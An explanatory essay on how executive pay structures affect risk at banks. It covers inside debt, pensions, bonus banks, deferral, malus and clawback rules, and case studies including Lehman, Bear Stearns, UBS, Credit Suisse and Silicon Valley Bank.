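The crisis that began in August 2007 hit every bank at about the same time, and few bankers had seen it coming. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (Van Bekkum, 2016) used it to test whether inside debt at the end of 2006 was linked to how banks fared up to March 2009. The sample was 319 US banks, large and small, whose chief executive or chief financial officer held some inside debt. The chief executives' median relative leverage ratio was 0.34, so most had more reason to side with shareholders than with creditors.

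The table shows the average for each measure and the difference associated with a one standard deviation increase in the chief executive's ratio, after controlling for bank size, debt, profitability and other pay. Van Bekkum calculated the first two differences, and the rest are calculated from his estimates in the same way.

| Measure | Average bank | Difference with a higher ratio |
|---|---|---|
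| Fall in share price, July 2007 to March 2009 | 53% | 8 points smaller |
| Average share-price loss on the worst 5% of days | 11.1% | 0.6 points smaller |
| Bad property loans and repossessed property, as a share of assets | 0.55% | 0.26 points smaller |
| Write-downs and loss provisions in 2007–08, as a share of assets | 3.3% | 0.8 points smaller |
| Growth in short-term "repo" borrowing, December 2006 to July 2007 | 11% | 18 points lower |

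These differences are substantial, but they correspond to a ratio about nine times as high, which is one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale Van Bekkum used. For the median chief executive, that would mean going from 0.34 to about 3. On these figures, a bank that doubled its chief executive's ratio could expect its share price to fall only about 2.5 points less.

The last row is the most informative, although it rests on only 100 banks. It covers the months before the crisis, when managers were still deciding how much to borrow against their banks' securities, so neither luck nor a rescue during the crisis can explain the result. Inside debt also mattered more at more heavily indebted banks, as the theory predicts. Banks with little inside debt gained more market value than other banks before 2007 and lost more afterwards.

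For inside debt, Van Bekkum reports one-tailed significance tests, which are lenient because they count only chance results in the predicted direction and so halve the usual p-value. Most of his main results would also pass the stricter two-tailed test. The bigger doubt is whether inside debt itself made banks safer, because banks in stable businesses may both pay generous pensions and survive crises.

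### Cautious managers and safe companies

Three explanations would produce these patterns even if inside debt had no effect on anyone's decisions:

- Cautious people may prefer a pension to stock options, and may also run companies cautiously.
- A manager who expects the company to survive has less to fear from lending it part of a salary.
- Old, slow-growing companies tend both to have generous pensions and to take few risks. Wei and Yermack note that inside debt is commonest in manufacturing, utilities and transport.

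Cen (2013) estimated individual chief executives' aversion to risk and found that the more risk-averse ones ran less risky companies. The results were similar when Cen judged risk aversion by how much the returns on the executives' deferred-pay accounts fluctuated. Age also makes it harder to tell whether inside debt reduces risk. In Sundaram and Yermack's sample, 7% of chief executives aged 51 to 55 had a relative leverage ratio above 1, compared with 22% of those aged 61 to 65. A company run by someone near retirement may be cautious for reasons unrelated to the pension.

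Economists try to isolate the effect of inside debt with an instrument, something that changes how much inside debt people hold but has no other connection with the risk their company takes. Van Bekkum used the executive's age, since pensions grow with years of service. He argued that age itself could make a banker either bolder or more careful. With this instrument, most of the results for chief executives were no longer statistically significant. For chief financial officers, the estimated effect on share-price losses more than doubled and stayed significant, while most other results were borderline.

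Van Bekkum finds the difference between the two officers' results somewhat reassuring, because a stable business would presumably affect the pay of both. The lack of the same result for chief executives is still awkward, since most proposals for debt-like pay are aimed at them. Age is also a doubtful instrument, because people may well become more careful as they get older.

Other researchers have used the typical amount of inside debt in a company's industry, or growth in the older population of its home state. The industry figure is weaker, because whatever makes an industry safe probably also affects how it pays its executives. Li and colleagues found that the link between inside debt and stable share prices grew stronger in the credit crisis of 2007–08, as one would expect if managers were protecting their pensions. But managers who were cautious by temperament would also have stood out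 more in a crisis, so the finding is consistent with either explanation.

Pension freezes come closer to an experiment. A company that freezes its pension plan stops adding to the benefits its staff have earned, so an executive's inside debt stops growing for reasons that usually have little to do with that executive's taste for risk. If inside debt restrains managers, companies should take more risk after a freeze. Choy, Lin and Officer reported in 2014 that companies' shares, earnings and credit all became riskier. But companies choose when to freeze their plans, often because they are short of money, which can itself make them riskier. A freeze also leaves the pension already earned in place, so it tests the effect of adding less inside debt, not of removing it.

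### Only exposed claims seem to count

Comparing different kinds of retirement pay is a better way to separate incentives from temperament. If managers' caution were the whole explanation, protected pensions should go with low risk just as exposed ones do. Anantharaman, Fang and Gong made this comparison in *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts*, using loans that companies took out in 2006–2008. Lenders charged less interest and imposed fewer conditions when the chief executive had more debt-like pay.

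The whole effect came from SERPs, the supplemental pensions that companies usually leave unfunded. Ordinary staff pensions, which have some funding and security, had no similar effect, and neither did the more flexible deferred-pay accounts. Lenders also charged less if the executive could collect only after the loan came due.

The three researchers used state income tax as their instrument. Executives in high-tax states have more to gain by postponing income, and a bank has no obvious reason to price a company's loan according to its chief executive's personal tax rate. This makes state tax a more convincing instrument than age. Its main weakness is that states differ in much besides taxes, including the industries they attract. Taxes should also affect deferred-pay accounts, which executives opt into, more than SERPs, which usually follow a formula, yet the effect came from the SERPs.

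Colonnello and colleagues found a similar pattern in the price of default insurance on US companies between 2006 and 2011. Inside debt was associated with cheaper insurance only if it was large and the executive stood to lose it in bankruptcy. A chief executive's shareholding was associated with more expensive insurance mainly under the same conditions, so a company has to consider both kinds of pay to judge the effect of either.

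Part of this pattern could also arise because some companies were already safe. Executives have most reason to protect their pensions, as the heads of Delta and American Airlines' parent did, when they doubt that the company will survive. An exposed pension may therefore be a sign that executives, who know the company best, are not worried about it. Even so, the contrast between SERPs and staff pensions is the strongest evidence that inside debt works through the fear of loss, because it fits the theory closely and temperament alone would not obviously produce it.

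### Getting out before the creditors

Inside debt gives managers an incentive to avoid risk only if they are still creditors when the firm gets into trouble, and many can withdraw their money before then. In the best-known case, Enron paid out more than $50 million early from its executives' deferred-pay accounts in the weeks before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Executives who had not withdrawn their money had to claim it as unsecured creditors. Congress responded in 2004 with section 409A of the tax code, which generally prevents executives from withdrawing deferred pay before a date fixed in advance.

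In *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay*, Jackson and Honigsberg (2014) set out two theories of why companies offer generous retirement benefits: the benefits align executives' interests with those of long-term creditors, or they are easier to hide from shareholders than other pay. They found that, on average, executives receive these payments more quickly as the company becomes riskier. They conclude that nobody should assume retirement pay curbs managers' appetite for risk, and that companies should have to disclose how they structure it.

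Retirement also ends the exposure if the executive takes the whole pension as a lump sum. Sundaram and Yermack found that chief executives whose pensions had become fully payable were 4.3 percentage points more likely to leave in a given year, when the average voluntary departure rate was 7.7%. Those who stayed on received about 50 cents in extra cash pay for each dollar of pension they gave up by not retiring.

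Executives can often reduce their exposure to the company less visibly by switching their deferred-pay accounts out of company stock. Some companies encourage them to choose that stock. Cambrea, Colonnello and colleagues (2019) report in *CEO Investment of Deferred Compensation Plans and Firm Performance* that Leggett & Platt, a manufacturer, gave executives a financial incentive to link their accounts to its stock, and that the insurer Aetna offered only its own stock or a fixed-income fund. Companies don't have to disclose what each executive chooses, so researchers infer it from whether the account's returns follow the share price. Jackson and Honigsberg found a correlation above 80% between the two at a large fraction of companies.

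Cambrea and colleagues found that, among US companies from 2006 to 2015, the link between chief executives' accounts and the share price weakened markedly in years when the company was in distress, and again in the financial crisis. Chief executives moved their accounts out of company stock faster than they sold their directly owned shares, possibly because investors watch those sales more closely. They seldom withdrew money from the accounts in bad times. Tax rules penalise such withdrawals, and the press notices them.

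Moving deferred pay out of company stock may not make managers reckless. Suppose an executive moves a $1 million account from company stock into a bond fund just before the shares lose most of their value. The company still owes the executive $1 million, and payment now depends only on whether the company can pay. The account has become more like debt, so the executive should become more careful, but only if he or she would lose a good part of the money in bankruptcy.

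Cambrea and colleagues think executives often would not. They cite evidence that between half and 90% of companies back these accounts informally, for example with a rabbi trust or life insurance. They also report that unsecured bondholders recover about 39 cents on the dollar on average, which they regard as a minimum for executives. An executive who recovered only 39 cents would lose $610,000 of the $1 million, which is a strong reason for caution. The case for recklessness holds only if executives recover much closer to the full amount. The disagreement is mainly about how much a rabbi trust protects executives in practice, since it gives them no protection in law.

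*Abandon ship*, an earlier version of the same work, reported that among 1,740 companies, distressed ones had riskier assets and paid more to borrow when the chief executive's account had stopped following the share price. The paper explains this with a model in which executives can hold investments that pay out exactly when the company defaults, which assumes that bankruptcy does not affect the account. The evidence is also consistent with executives moving their money because they see the danger growing. The 2019 version keeps the finding about the accounts but presents greater risk-taking only as a possible implication of the model.

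### Accidents and pollution

All the studies described here measure risk to the company's shareholders and creditors, using share prices, interest rates, borrowing, investment and the chance of default. None of them counts accidents, injuries or pollution. A manager who borrows less may also run safer plants, but we can't tell that from the evidence on borrowing, and a manager trying to save cash for creditors might spend less on maintenance.

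Inside debt also does not penalize a manager for a disaster that the company survives. Tony Hayward was chief executive of BP during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, which killed eleven workers. He left the job that year with a pension worth more than £11 million, which BP could still pay.

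## How do bonus banks, deferral and clawback work, and do they change behaviour?

Tony Hayward's pension was safe because BP survived the oil spill. A bonus bank can cost a manager money after any bad year, even if the company survives.

Suppose a bank credits the head of a trading desk with 1% of the desk's yearly profit and deducts 1% of any loss. Each year it pays out a third of any positive balance and carries the rest forward. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

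| Year | Desk's result | Credit or deduction | Balance | Paid out | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90m profit | +900 | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| 2 | $60m profit | +600 | 1,200 | 400 | 800 |
| 3 | $100m profit | +1,000 | 1,800 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 4 | $200m loss | −2,000 | −800 | 0 | −800 |
| 5 | $110m profit | +1,100 | 300 | 100 | 200 |

An ordinary bonus of 1% of each year's profit would have paid this manager $3.6 million. The bonus bank pays $1.4 million and leaves $200,000 in the account. Together these equal 1% of the desk's $160 million net profit over the five years.

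This works only if the manager stays. The loss in year 4 wipes out the $1.2 million in the account and leaves a debt of $800,000 that only future bonuses can repay. A manager who resigns never repays it. If a rival offers the same terms with a new account, the manager immediately receives $367,000 for year 5's work instead of $100,000.

A manager who stays may become more reckless. Suppose the desk can earn $60 million for certain or take a gamble with equal odds of making or losing $200 million. The manager will eventually collect any positive balance and quit if the balance is negative. The table shows what each choice is worth to the manager, again in thousands of dollars.

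| Balance at the start of the year | Safe choice | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,200 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 0 | 600 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| −800 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 600 |

The manager refuses the gamble only if the account holds more than $800,000. An empty account restrains the manager no better than an ordinary bonus. With a deficit of $800,000, the safe choice pays nothing, so the manager has the same reason to gamble as Enron's managers had. The employer could cancel the deficit to keep the manager, but the balance would then be zero, still too low to prevent the gamble, and other managers would learn that the employer forgives large losses.

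Hedge funds have a similar problem. Many charge performance fees only on gains above the fund's previous peak, so an earlier loss acts like a negative balance in a bonus bank. But after poor results, investors tend to withdraw their money and managers tend to close the fund, so managers often don't work off the loss.

### The UBS plan

In autumn 2008 the Swiss government put 6 billion Swiss francs into UBS, a large bank with heavy losses on US mortgages, and demanded a say in its pay policy. RNZ's *Bonus system axed at UBS* described UBS as the first large European lender to radically overhaul executive pay. According to eFinancialCareers' *What's in Your Malus Envelope?* (2008), the plan UBS announced on 17 November would hold at least two-thirds of each affected person's pay in an account and reduce the balance if the results of the bank or the person's division later fell.

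Blank Rome's *UBS Adopts System of Yearly Account Revision for Analysts* (2008) explains that UBS would pay a third of the bonus immediately and could pay another third the following year, after adjusting the balance. If UBS made a loss, it would award no bonus and deduct a malus from the cash balance, according to a UBS statement quoted by Expatica. *UBS's revised pay plan*, by the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates, lists breaches of risk limits and missed personal objectives among the other triggers for a malus.

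Guerdon Associates also reports that the balance would stay at risk for three years after an executive left, so resigning just before a hidden loss appeared would not protect the money. The rule could do little to discourage executives from leaving if their accounts were already empty, and they had the most to gain by leaving. Blank Rome reported that many insiders expected UBS to lose some of its best people because of the system.

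The plan applied from 2009, so it did not help UBS recover what it had already paid. UBS was still taking legal advice on whether it could claw back earlier bonuses, and meanwhile relied on persuasion. *Former UBS executives return bonuses* reports that one group of former senior executives gave up 22 million francs in salaries and bonuses, and that the chairman, Peter Kurer, was still holding talks in the hope that more would follow. An employer that wants the right to take pay back needs to put it in the contract before anything goes wrong.

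The Swiss regulator, FINMA, also limited UBS's variable pay for 2008 to 1.8 billion francs, and allowed the bank to pay the deferred part over several years only under very strict conditions (*Severe reduction in variable compensation at UBS*, 2009).

### How long should an employer wait?

Deferring pay for longer gives bad decisions more time to come to light, but employees value later pay less and so ask for more of it. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyses this trade-off. The best payment date depends on how quickly the employee's actions become known and how impatient the employee is.

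Suppose a banker can gain $100,000 by approving loans without checking them. Unchecked loans go wrong and checked ones never do, though the problems take time to appear. The employer cancels the bonus if a problem appears before the payment date. The banker values money 10% less for each year of delay. The third column shows the smallest bonus that keeps the banker careful, and the fourth shows the bonus the employer needs to offer if a rival also offers the banker $250,000 today.

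| Years of deferral | Chance that the problem has appeared | Bonus needed | Bonus needed to match a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $556,000 | $556,000 |
| 2 | 40% | $309,000 | $309,000 |
| 4 | 70% | $218,000 | $381,000 |
| 7 | 80% | $261,000 | $523,000 |

With a four-year wait, a bonus of $218,000 is worth about $143,000 to the banker today. A careless banker has a 70% chance of losing it, for an average loss of $100,000, which just cancels the gain from carelessness. With a shorter wait, too little carelessness comes to light, so the employer has to put a larger bonus at risk. With a seven-year wait, only slightly more comes to light than with four, and the employer has to pay extra for the delay.

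The rival's offer shortens the best delay from four years to two, because the banker must now receive at least $250,000 in today's money and a longer delay makes that more expensive to provide. The 2017 draft of *Only time will tell* likewise finds that deferral is shorter when the employee has better alternatives. In the 2019 version, an employee who also dislikes risk receives payments on more dates, with a higher performance hurdle for the later ones.

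The deferral period that costs the employer least may still be too short for everyone else. A bank's owners don't bear all the losses if it collapses, so they have less reason than depositors or taxpayers to pay for a long deferral. This is the argument for a compulsory minimum, but a minimum may also raise the employer's costs. If the law required seven years, the employer would have to offer $523,000 instead of $309,000 to keep this banker from joining a rival.

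### Managers who hide a rare disaster

Deferral works less well when the bad outcome is very unlikely in any one year. Suppose an unskilled fund manager has $100 million of clients' money and sells insurance against a rare event that has a 1 in 11 chance of happening each year. Buyers pay a fair price of $10 million, and the fund must pay them $110 million if the event occurs. In most years the fund grows by 10%, but if the event occurs it loses everything. On average the clients gain nothing.

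The manager can make disaster less likely by aiming for a smaller gain. To show a 2% gain, the manager collects $2 million for selling $102 million of cover against an event with a 1 in 51 chance.

| Apparent gain each year | Chance of no disaster for 4 years | For 7 years | For 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 51% | 39% |
| 2% | 92% | 87% | 82% |

Even if clients held back the entire bonus for ten years and cancelled it if a disaster happened, the more patient pretender would still collect it four times out of five. Until a disaster happens, the pretender's record is identical to that of a skilled manager who earns 2% more than the market, so a contract based only on returns has to pay them the same.

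*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) uses this kind of mimicry to show that unskilled managers can exploit any fee that carries no penalty for poor results. A later version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, finds that unskilled managers still capture a sizeable part of the fees meant for skilled ones when clients postpone payment, claw back bonuses or impose penalties. The abstract of the published article concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone.

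A large enough penalty can deter the pretender in the example. With a bonus of $1 million after four years and an apparent gain of 10%, a disaster would have to cost the manager more than about $2.15 million for the scheme to be unprofitable on average. Because that exceeds the bonus, the manager would have to pledge personal money, which many could not afford to do. Skilled managers could also refuse such terms, because their strategies might fail through bad luck. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* nevertheless recommends a negative fee after very poor results, because managers who stay only a few years may have little reason to guard against sudden market falls.

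Foster and Young's result applies less strongly inside a bank because it assumes that whoever sets the pay sees only the returns. They say that knowing the manager's positions and strategy changes the problem. A bank's risk department can look at a trader's positions and ask what would happen to them in a crash. Deferred pay is therefore a poor substitute for inspection, and it works best where the bank also checks how its staff earn their profits.

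### Compulsory deferral in 2026

The UK introduced pay rules for banks in 2010, with a minimum deferral of three years. Changes made in 2015, which applied from 2016, raised this to seven years for the most senior managers and five for some other staff. A parliamentary commission had wanted regulators to be able to defer much of bankers' pay for up to ten years. *CP16/24* (2024), from the two UK bank regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed cutting the seven years to five. After industry feedback, the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) went further and set a four-year minimum for everyone the deferral rules cover.

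The rules cover "material risk takers", staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's safety. A bank may exempt those who earn no more than £660,000, if no more than 33% of their pay is variable. For the rest, banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. The table shows the effect on a £1 million bonus for a highly paid senior manager, assuming equal instalments.

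| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Instalments | £120,000 a year in years 3 to 7 | £117,000 a year in years 1 to 4 |
| Still unpaid after the third year's instalment | £480,000 | £117,000 |

The PRA defended the four-year minimum with its own analysis of how long banks take to discover the results of bad risk-taking. Banks discovered 70% of these results within four years and fewer than half within three. The data came from large banks' reports for 2018 to 2022, and the regulators call the findings indicative.

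The 70% figure makes the new rule look stronger than it is. Banks discover more than half of the problems after the third year, when no more than £117,000 of the original £1 million bonus would still be open to malus. After the fourth year, none would be. The regulators point out that banks can freeze payments during an investigation and cut more recent awards for an older mistake. Someone who earned the same bonus every year would have £1.17 million unpaid just after each new award. The gap therefore matters most for people who have left or retired.

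Clawback is meant to cover part of the gap, and CP16/24 describes clawback periods of five to seven years after the award. Even these are too short for some kinds of harm. Between 2011 and 2017, UK banks faced fines and compensation for conduct related to payment protection insurance, a product sold alongside loans, that was under way at least a decade earlier.

The regulators cut the deferral period partly to help UK banks recruit. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) also says the change should reverse a shift towards fixed pay, which banks cannot reduce after a failure.

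The European Union still has more detailed rules, which require at least four years of deferral, and five for senior managers of significant banks. They also cap variable pay at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval. The UK dropped this cap in 2023. WTW's *The Prudential Regulation Authority shake-up and the quest for talent* (2025) calls the evidence that the EU system has clearly reduced risk "at best, mixed", although WTW is a consultancy that advises companies on pay.

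The United States has no equivalent. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, told six federal agencies to write joint rules against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial firms with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and again in 2016. The 2016 version would have made the largest firms defer 60% of senior executives' annual incentive pay for four years. Some of the agencies proposed it again in 2024, without the Federal Reserve, but they have not adopted a final rule. A separate US rule requires listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on misstated accounts, but it does not cover bonuses earned on reckless bets that the company reported accurately.

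### When a new employer pays the forfeited bonus

Most employers cancel unpaid bonuses when someone resigns to join a competitor. The new employer often makes up the loss, and bankers call this a buy-out. If a rival replaces a banker's £600,000 of deferred pay with the same amount in cash, the old bank can no longer cancel that money. A banker who suspects that an old decision is about to go wrong therefore has a strong reason to look for another job.

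UK rules for larger banks stop bankers from using a buyout to escape cuts to their awards. A new employer that buys out an award must keep its original terms, including deferral, malus and clawback. If the old bank finds that the banker is to blame for a failure, the new one has to reduce the award.

The roughly 150 small firms no longer have to follow the rule. The FCA acknowledged that risk takers might move to such a firm to get their money immediately, but judged the danger low because deferral would already have made these staff careful when making decisions. This reasoning is incomplete, because a banker who expects a buy-out from the start has less reason to be careful. The better defence is that small firms seldom offer buy-outs, though the regulators expect the exemption to make buy-outs easier to offer.

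### Did the rules change pay and risk?

*Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, a 2022 Bank of England study by Sakalauskaite and Harris, tested the theory's prediction that employees want compensation for delay. The researchers used regulatory records from six major UK banks for 2014 to 2019. In 2016 the UK lengthened deferral for some senior staff but not for others at the same banks, so the unaffected staff served as a comparison.

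Total pay rose more in 2016 for staff who faced the longer deferral. Where banks had deferred more than the law required, they also cut the excess by nearly half, although it had averaged only about 5% of bonuses. Some of the affected staff may have been promoted that year, and the most senior also became personally accountable to regulators for their areas of work, either of which could have raised pay. But pay still rose among staff affected only by the longer deferral, so accountability probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

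The bonus cap had a similar side effect. Staff whose bonuses exceeded 175% of fixed pay, close to the limit, had fixed pay growth about 5% higher in the following year than comparable colleagues, and their total pay did not grow significantly more slowly. The cap therefore moved some pay into fixed pay, which is not subject to malus, though only about 4% of the staff studied were close to the limit.

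Sakalauskaite and Harris did not measure risk-taking, but they cite Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), who compared UK banks with non-financial companies and with banks in other countries after the UK's first pay code. The UK banks became less exposed to systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one institution spreads through the financial system, and contributed less to it. This is the most direct evidence that compulsory rules made banks safer. The study cannot separate the effect of deferral from that of the code's other requirements, such as payment in shares, and UK banks faced many other changes after the crisis.

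Laboratory experiments can test the parts of a bonus scheme separately. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, asked volunteers to choose one of six investments on behalf of an imaginary bank, and paid them real bonuses. One group received a share of any gain, another received the same share up to a cap, and a third received the same share only if the investment did not lose money in the following period, which is a simple form of malus. The volunteers also chose how to invest an imaginary inheritance of their own, which showed how much risk they preferred to take.

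Volunteers who shared in the gains but not the losses took more risk for the bank than they had with their own inheritance. Those with a cap or malus chose high-risk investments less often than those with neither. The cap and malus stopped making a significant difference when only volunteers who reached a high target got a bonus. A safe investment could not reach the target, so it earned no bonus even if it later held its value, and volunteers in all three groups moved towards riskier investments.

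Malus did not seem to discourage work in an experiment where volunteers could uncover extra investments by solving arithmetic problems. The researchers measured effort by how many problems they attempted, and reported the figures in a poster.

| Group | Average number of problems attempted | Share who attempted none |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gains | 11.5 | 8.8% |
| Share of gains, with a cap | 8.8 | 19.3% |
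| Share of gains, with malus | 10.3 | 6.8% |

Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran a follow-up with 253 participants. People took more risk when their bonus depended on beating their peers, and malus and caps then restrained them much less. They took less risk when they received a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. Both experiments used small sums and short periods, so they are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size in a bank.

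The experiments also applied malus automatically, while in a real bank a committee decides whether a colleague should lose money. The PRA examined risk events that had led UK banks to apply malus to at least some staff, and in 80% of them no senior manager lost any pay. The regulators found little evidence that banks consistently adjusted pay further up the management chain, even though their guidance already told banks not to limit cuts to the people directly at fault. These findings cover malus, which is easier to apply than clawback.

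Since October 2025, UK banks have had to consider cutting the pay of managers responsible for an area where something went wrong, even if the bank lost no money. Some banks asked how serious an incident had to be and what would count as a reasonable cut. The PRA declined to set a threshold and left the decision to each bank.

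## What did bankers lose when their banks failed?

When a bank fails, its managers can lose far more than a bonus, especially if they own many of its shares. Bank failures are therefore a rough test of whether people with a lot to lose take more care. In the 2007–08 crisis, the bank chiefs with the largest stakes did no better than the rest, and economists disagree about why.

### Chief executives with large stakes

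*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 large US banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth $35.6 million, more than eight times a year's pay. If large stakes make people careful, the banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have done best in the crisis.

Banks whose chief executives held larger stakes did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each stake by how much the chief executive would gain if the share price rose by 1%. A stake one standard deviation larger, which on their logarithmic scale means nearly five times as large, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The pattern held when they left out investment banks. It was weaker when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares, and that percentage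 had no significant link with share returns. Cash bonuses and stock options made no clear difference once they allowed for bank size and other characteristics.

The banks' chief executives held shares worth an average of $61.5 million at the end of 2006, and had lost an average of $31.5 million on them by the end of 2008. The median loss was only $5.1 million, because a few very large holdings raised the average. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reported trades that would have protected them against a fall in the share price. They conclude that the chief executives probably took risks they expected to benefit shareholders, and were wrong.

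Their result concerns shares, which reward risk-shifting in an indebted company. By contrast, research on inside debt in the same crisis found smaller losses at banks that owed their chief executives more.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held the two largest stakes in the sample, worth $1,062 million and $911.5 million. JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns in an emergency sale in March 2008, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy that September. Cayne received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007. Fuld's shares, worth $931 million at their peak, became almost worthless. Several commentators took these losses as proof that pay had not encouraged the two banks to take excessive risks.

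Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, looked at a longer period, 2000 to 2008. They compared what the top five executives at each bank took out, excluding salaries, with the value of their holdings at the start.

| Top five executives, $ millions in 2009 prices | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Share sales, after the cost of buying shares | 1,106 | 850 |
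| Holdings left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their investment. JPMorgan paid about a quarter of the January 2000 price for each Bear Stearns share. The executives kept all their earlier bonuses because neither bank's contracts required any repayment.

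These estimates probably understate the gains, because Bebchuk and colleagues counted undisclosed pay as zero and tended to overvalue the starting holdings. But the gains were very uneven. Fuld took out $523 million against starting holdings of $301 million. Cayne, who kept more than twice as many shares as he sold, took out $388 million against $360 million, a gain of only about $28 million. His four colleagues together gained about $636 million.

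Both banks already made executives wait five years before selling shares they received as pay. This did little to restrain long-serving executives, because each year they could sell the shares awarded five years earlier. Lehman also granted options that executives could use sooner if the share price rose. The options it granted in February 2000 were due to become usable after four and a half years, but the share price rose enough that executives could use them within the same financial year.

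### Incentives or mistaken belief?

Both sets of figures can be right because they cover different periods. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measure what chief executives lost from the end of 2006, while Bebchuk and colleagues measure how executives fared over the whole period in which they built up the risks. Fuld could lose more than $900 million from the peak and still come out ahead, partly because the peak value included gains from the risky business itself.

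Suppose an executive holds $100 million of a bank's shares. A risky strategy lets the executive take out an extra $20 million a year in bonuses and share sales, but there is a 10% chance each year that the bank fails and the shares become worthless. The average loss is $10 million a year, so the executive gains on average. If the bank fails just after the seventh payment, the executive has lost $100 million of shares and taken out an extra $140 million.

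The example shows that an executive can have a bad incentive even if he eventually suffers a large loss. It cannot show that the incentive drove anyone's decisions, and Bebchuk and colleagues say the same of their own figures. They agree with Fahlenbrach and Stulz that the executives did not foresee the collapse, because executives who did would have sold everything they could.

The evidence that executives acted on mistaken beliefs is strong, but it does not rule out pay as a cause. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's comparison is evidence against the idea that cash bonuses were to blame. However, they did not compare banks by how much their chief executives had made from selling shares in earlier years, and those sales brought executives most of their money at Bear Stearns and Lehman. Bebchuk and colleagues studied only those two banks, which both collapsed. To show that cashing out encouraged recklessness,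 they would also need to study surviving banks whose executives sold as freely.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, went further than most in making its staff share its losses. In December 2008 it announced that it would pay part of senior bankers' bonuses in claims on up to $5 billion of its own hard-to-sell assets, mainly risky corporate loans and commercial mortgage debt. This gave the bankers a reason to manage the assets well, but the plan came too late to affect the decision to buy them.

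From 2014 the bank paid part of its deferred bonuses as contingent capital awards. The awards paid interest, but the bank would cancel them if its capital fell below a set level or if the regulator judged that it needed rescuing. They resembled the bank's AT1 bonds, which it could also write off in a crisis.

In March 2023, after customers had withdrawn large sums, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. FINMA ordered the bank to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. Bankers' contingent capital awards, which were designed to resemble debt, were wiped out too. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before any creditor does, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs, so bankers with deferred shares kept something.

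The government also acted against the remaining bonuses. The Federal Council (2023), Switzerland's cabinet, announced on 21 March that the finance department had temporarily suspended some deferred pay for years up to 2022. In May the department ordered the bank to cancel all outstanding bonuses for the executive board, half for the level below, and a quarter for the level below that. The order affected about 1,000 people.

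The Swiss government's cuts to Credit Suisse bonuses could apply only to money the bank had not yet paid. Rotzinger (2026), in *Keller-Sutter durfte CS-Bankern die Boni streichen*, reports that Credit Suisse paid 32 billion francs in bonuses over the ten years before its collapse, while losing 3.2 billion francs overall. Markets Media's *Swiss Government Cuts Credit Suisse Bonuses* (2023) reports that the government also told the bank to examine whether it could recover bonuses already paid.

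Twelve of the managers who went to court won in the Federal Administrative Court in 2025, according to the court's *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025). The court treated the bonuses as contractual claims, which the constitution protects as property. The government had relied on Article 10a of the Banking Act, which allows it to restrict pay at a bank that receives state aid. The judges held that the article permits only temporary measures, and all the aid had ended by August 2023. The Federal Supreme Court then kept the bonuses frozen during the appeal, according to Bluewin's *Federal Court halts bonus payments to former CS managers*.

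On 15 October 2026 the Federal Supreme Court sided with the government and UBS. La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026) reports that the judges considered Article 10a sufficient basis for permanent cuts. They found it unacceptable for public money to fund bonuses for the years when the crisis took shape, and thought it irrelevant that the bank had since repaid its emergency loans. UBS had a financial interest in the result because it had taken over Credit Suisse's obligations to its staff.

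In the bondholders' separate case, the Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2025 that FINMA's write-off of the AT1 bonds also lacked a legal basis. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) described that dispute as still pending a year later.

The cancelled awards' effect on earlier behaviour is hard to judge, because nobody knows how the bank would have acted without them. They did not prevent its worst trading disaster. In March 2021, seven years after the first contingent capital awards, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a single client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed. The cuts under Article 10a probably had even less influence, because staff would have had to expect a government rescue and guess how the courts would read a law on which two courts later disagreed.

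### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 after a run by its depositors. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had sold about $3.6 million of shares eleven days earlier, under a trading plan he had set up in January. The bank also paid staff their annual bonuses on the day it failed. The sale and the bonuses both put money beyond the reach of malus just before it would have applied, though neither proves that anyone foresaw the run.

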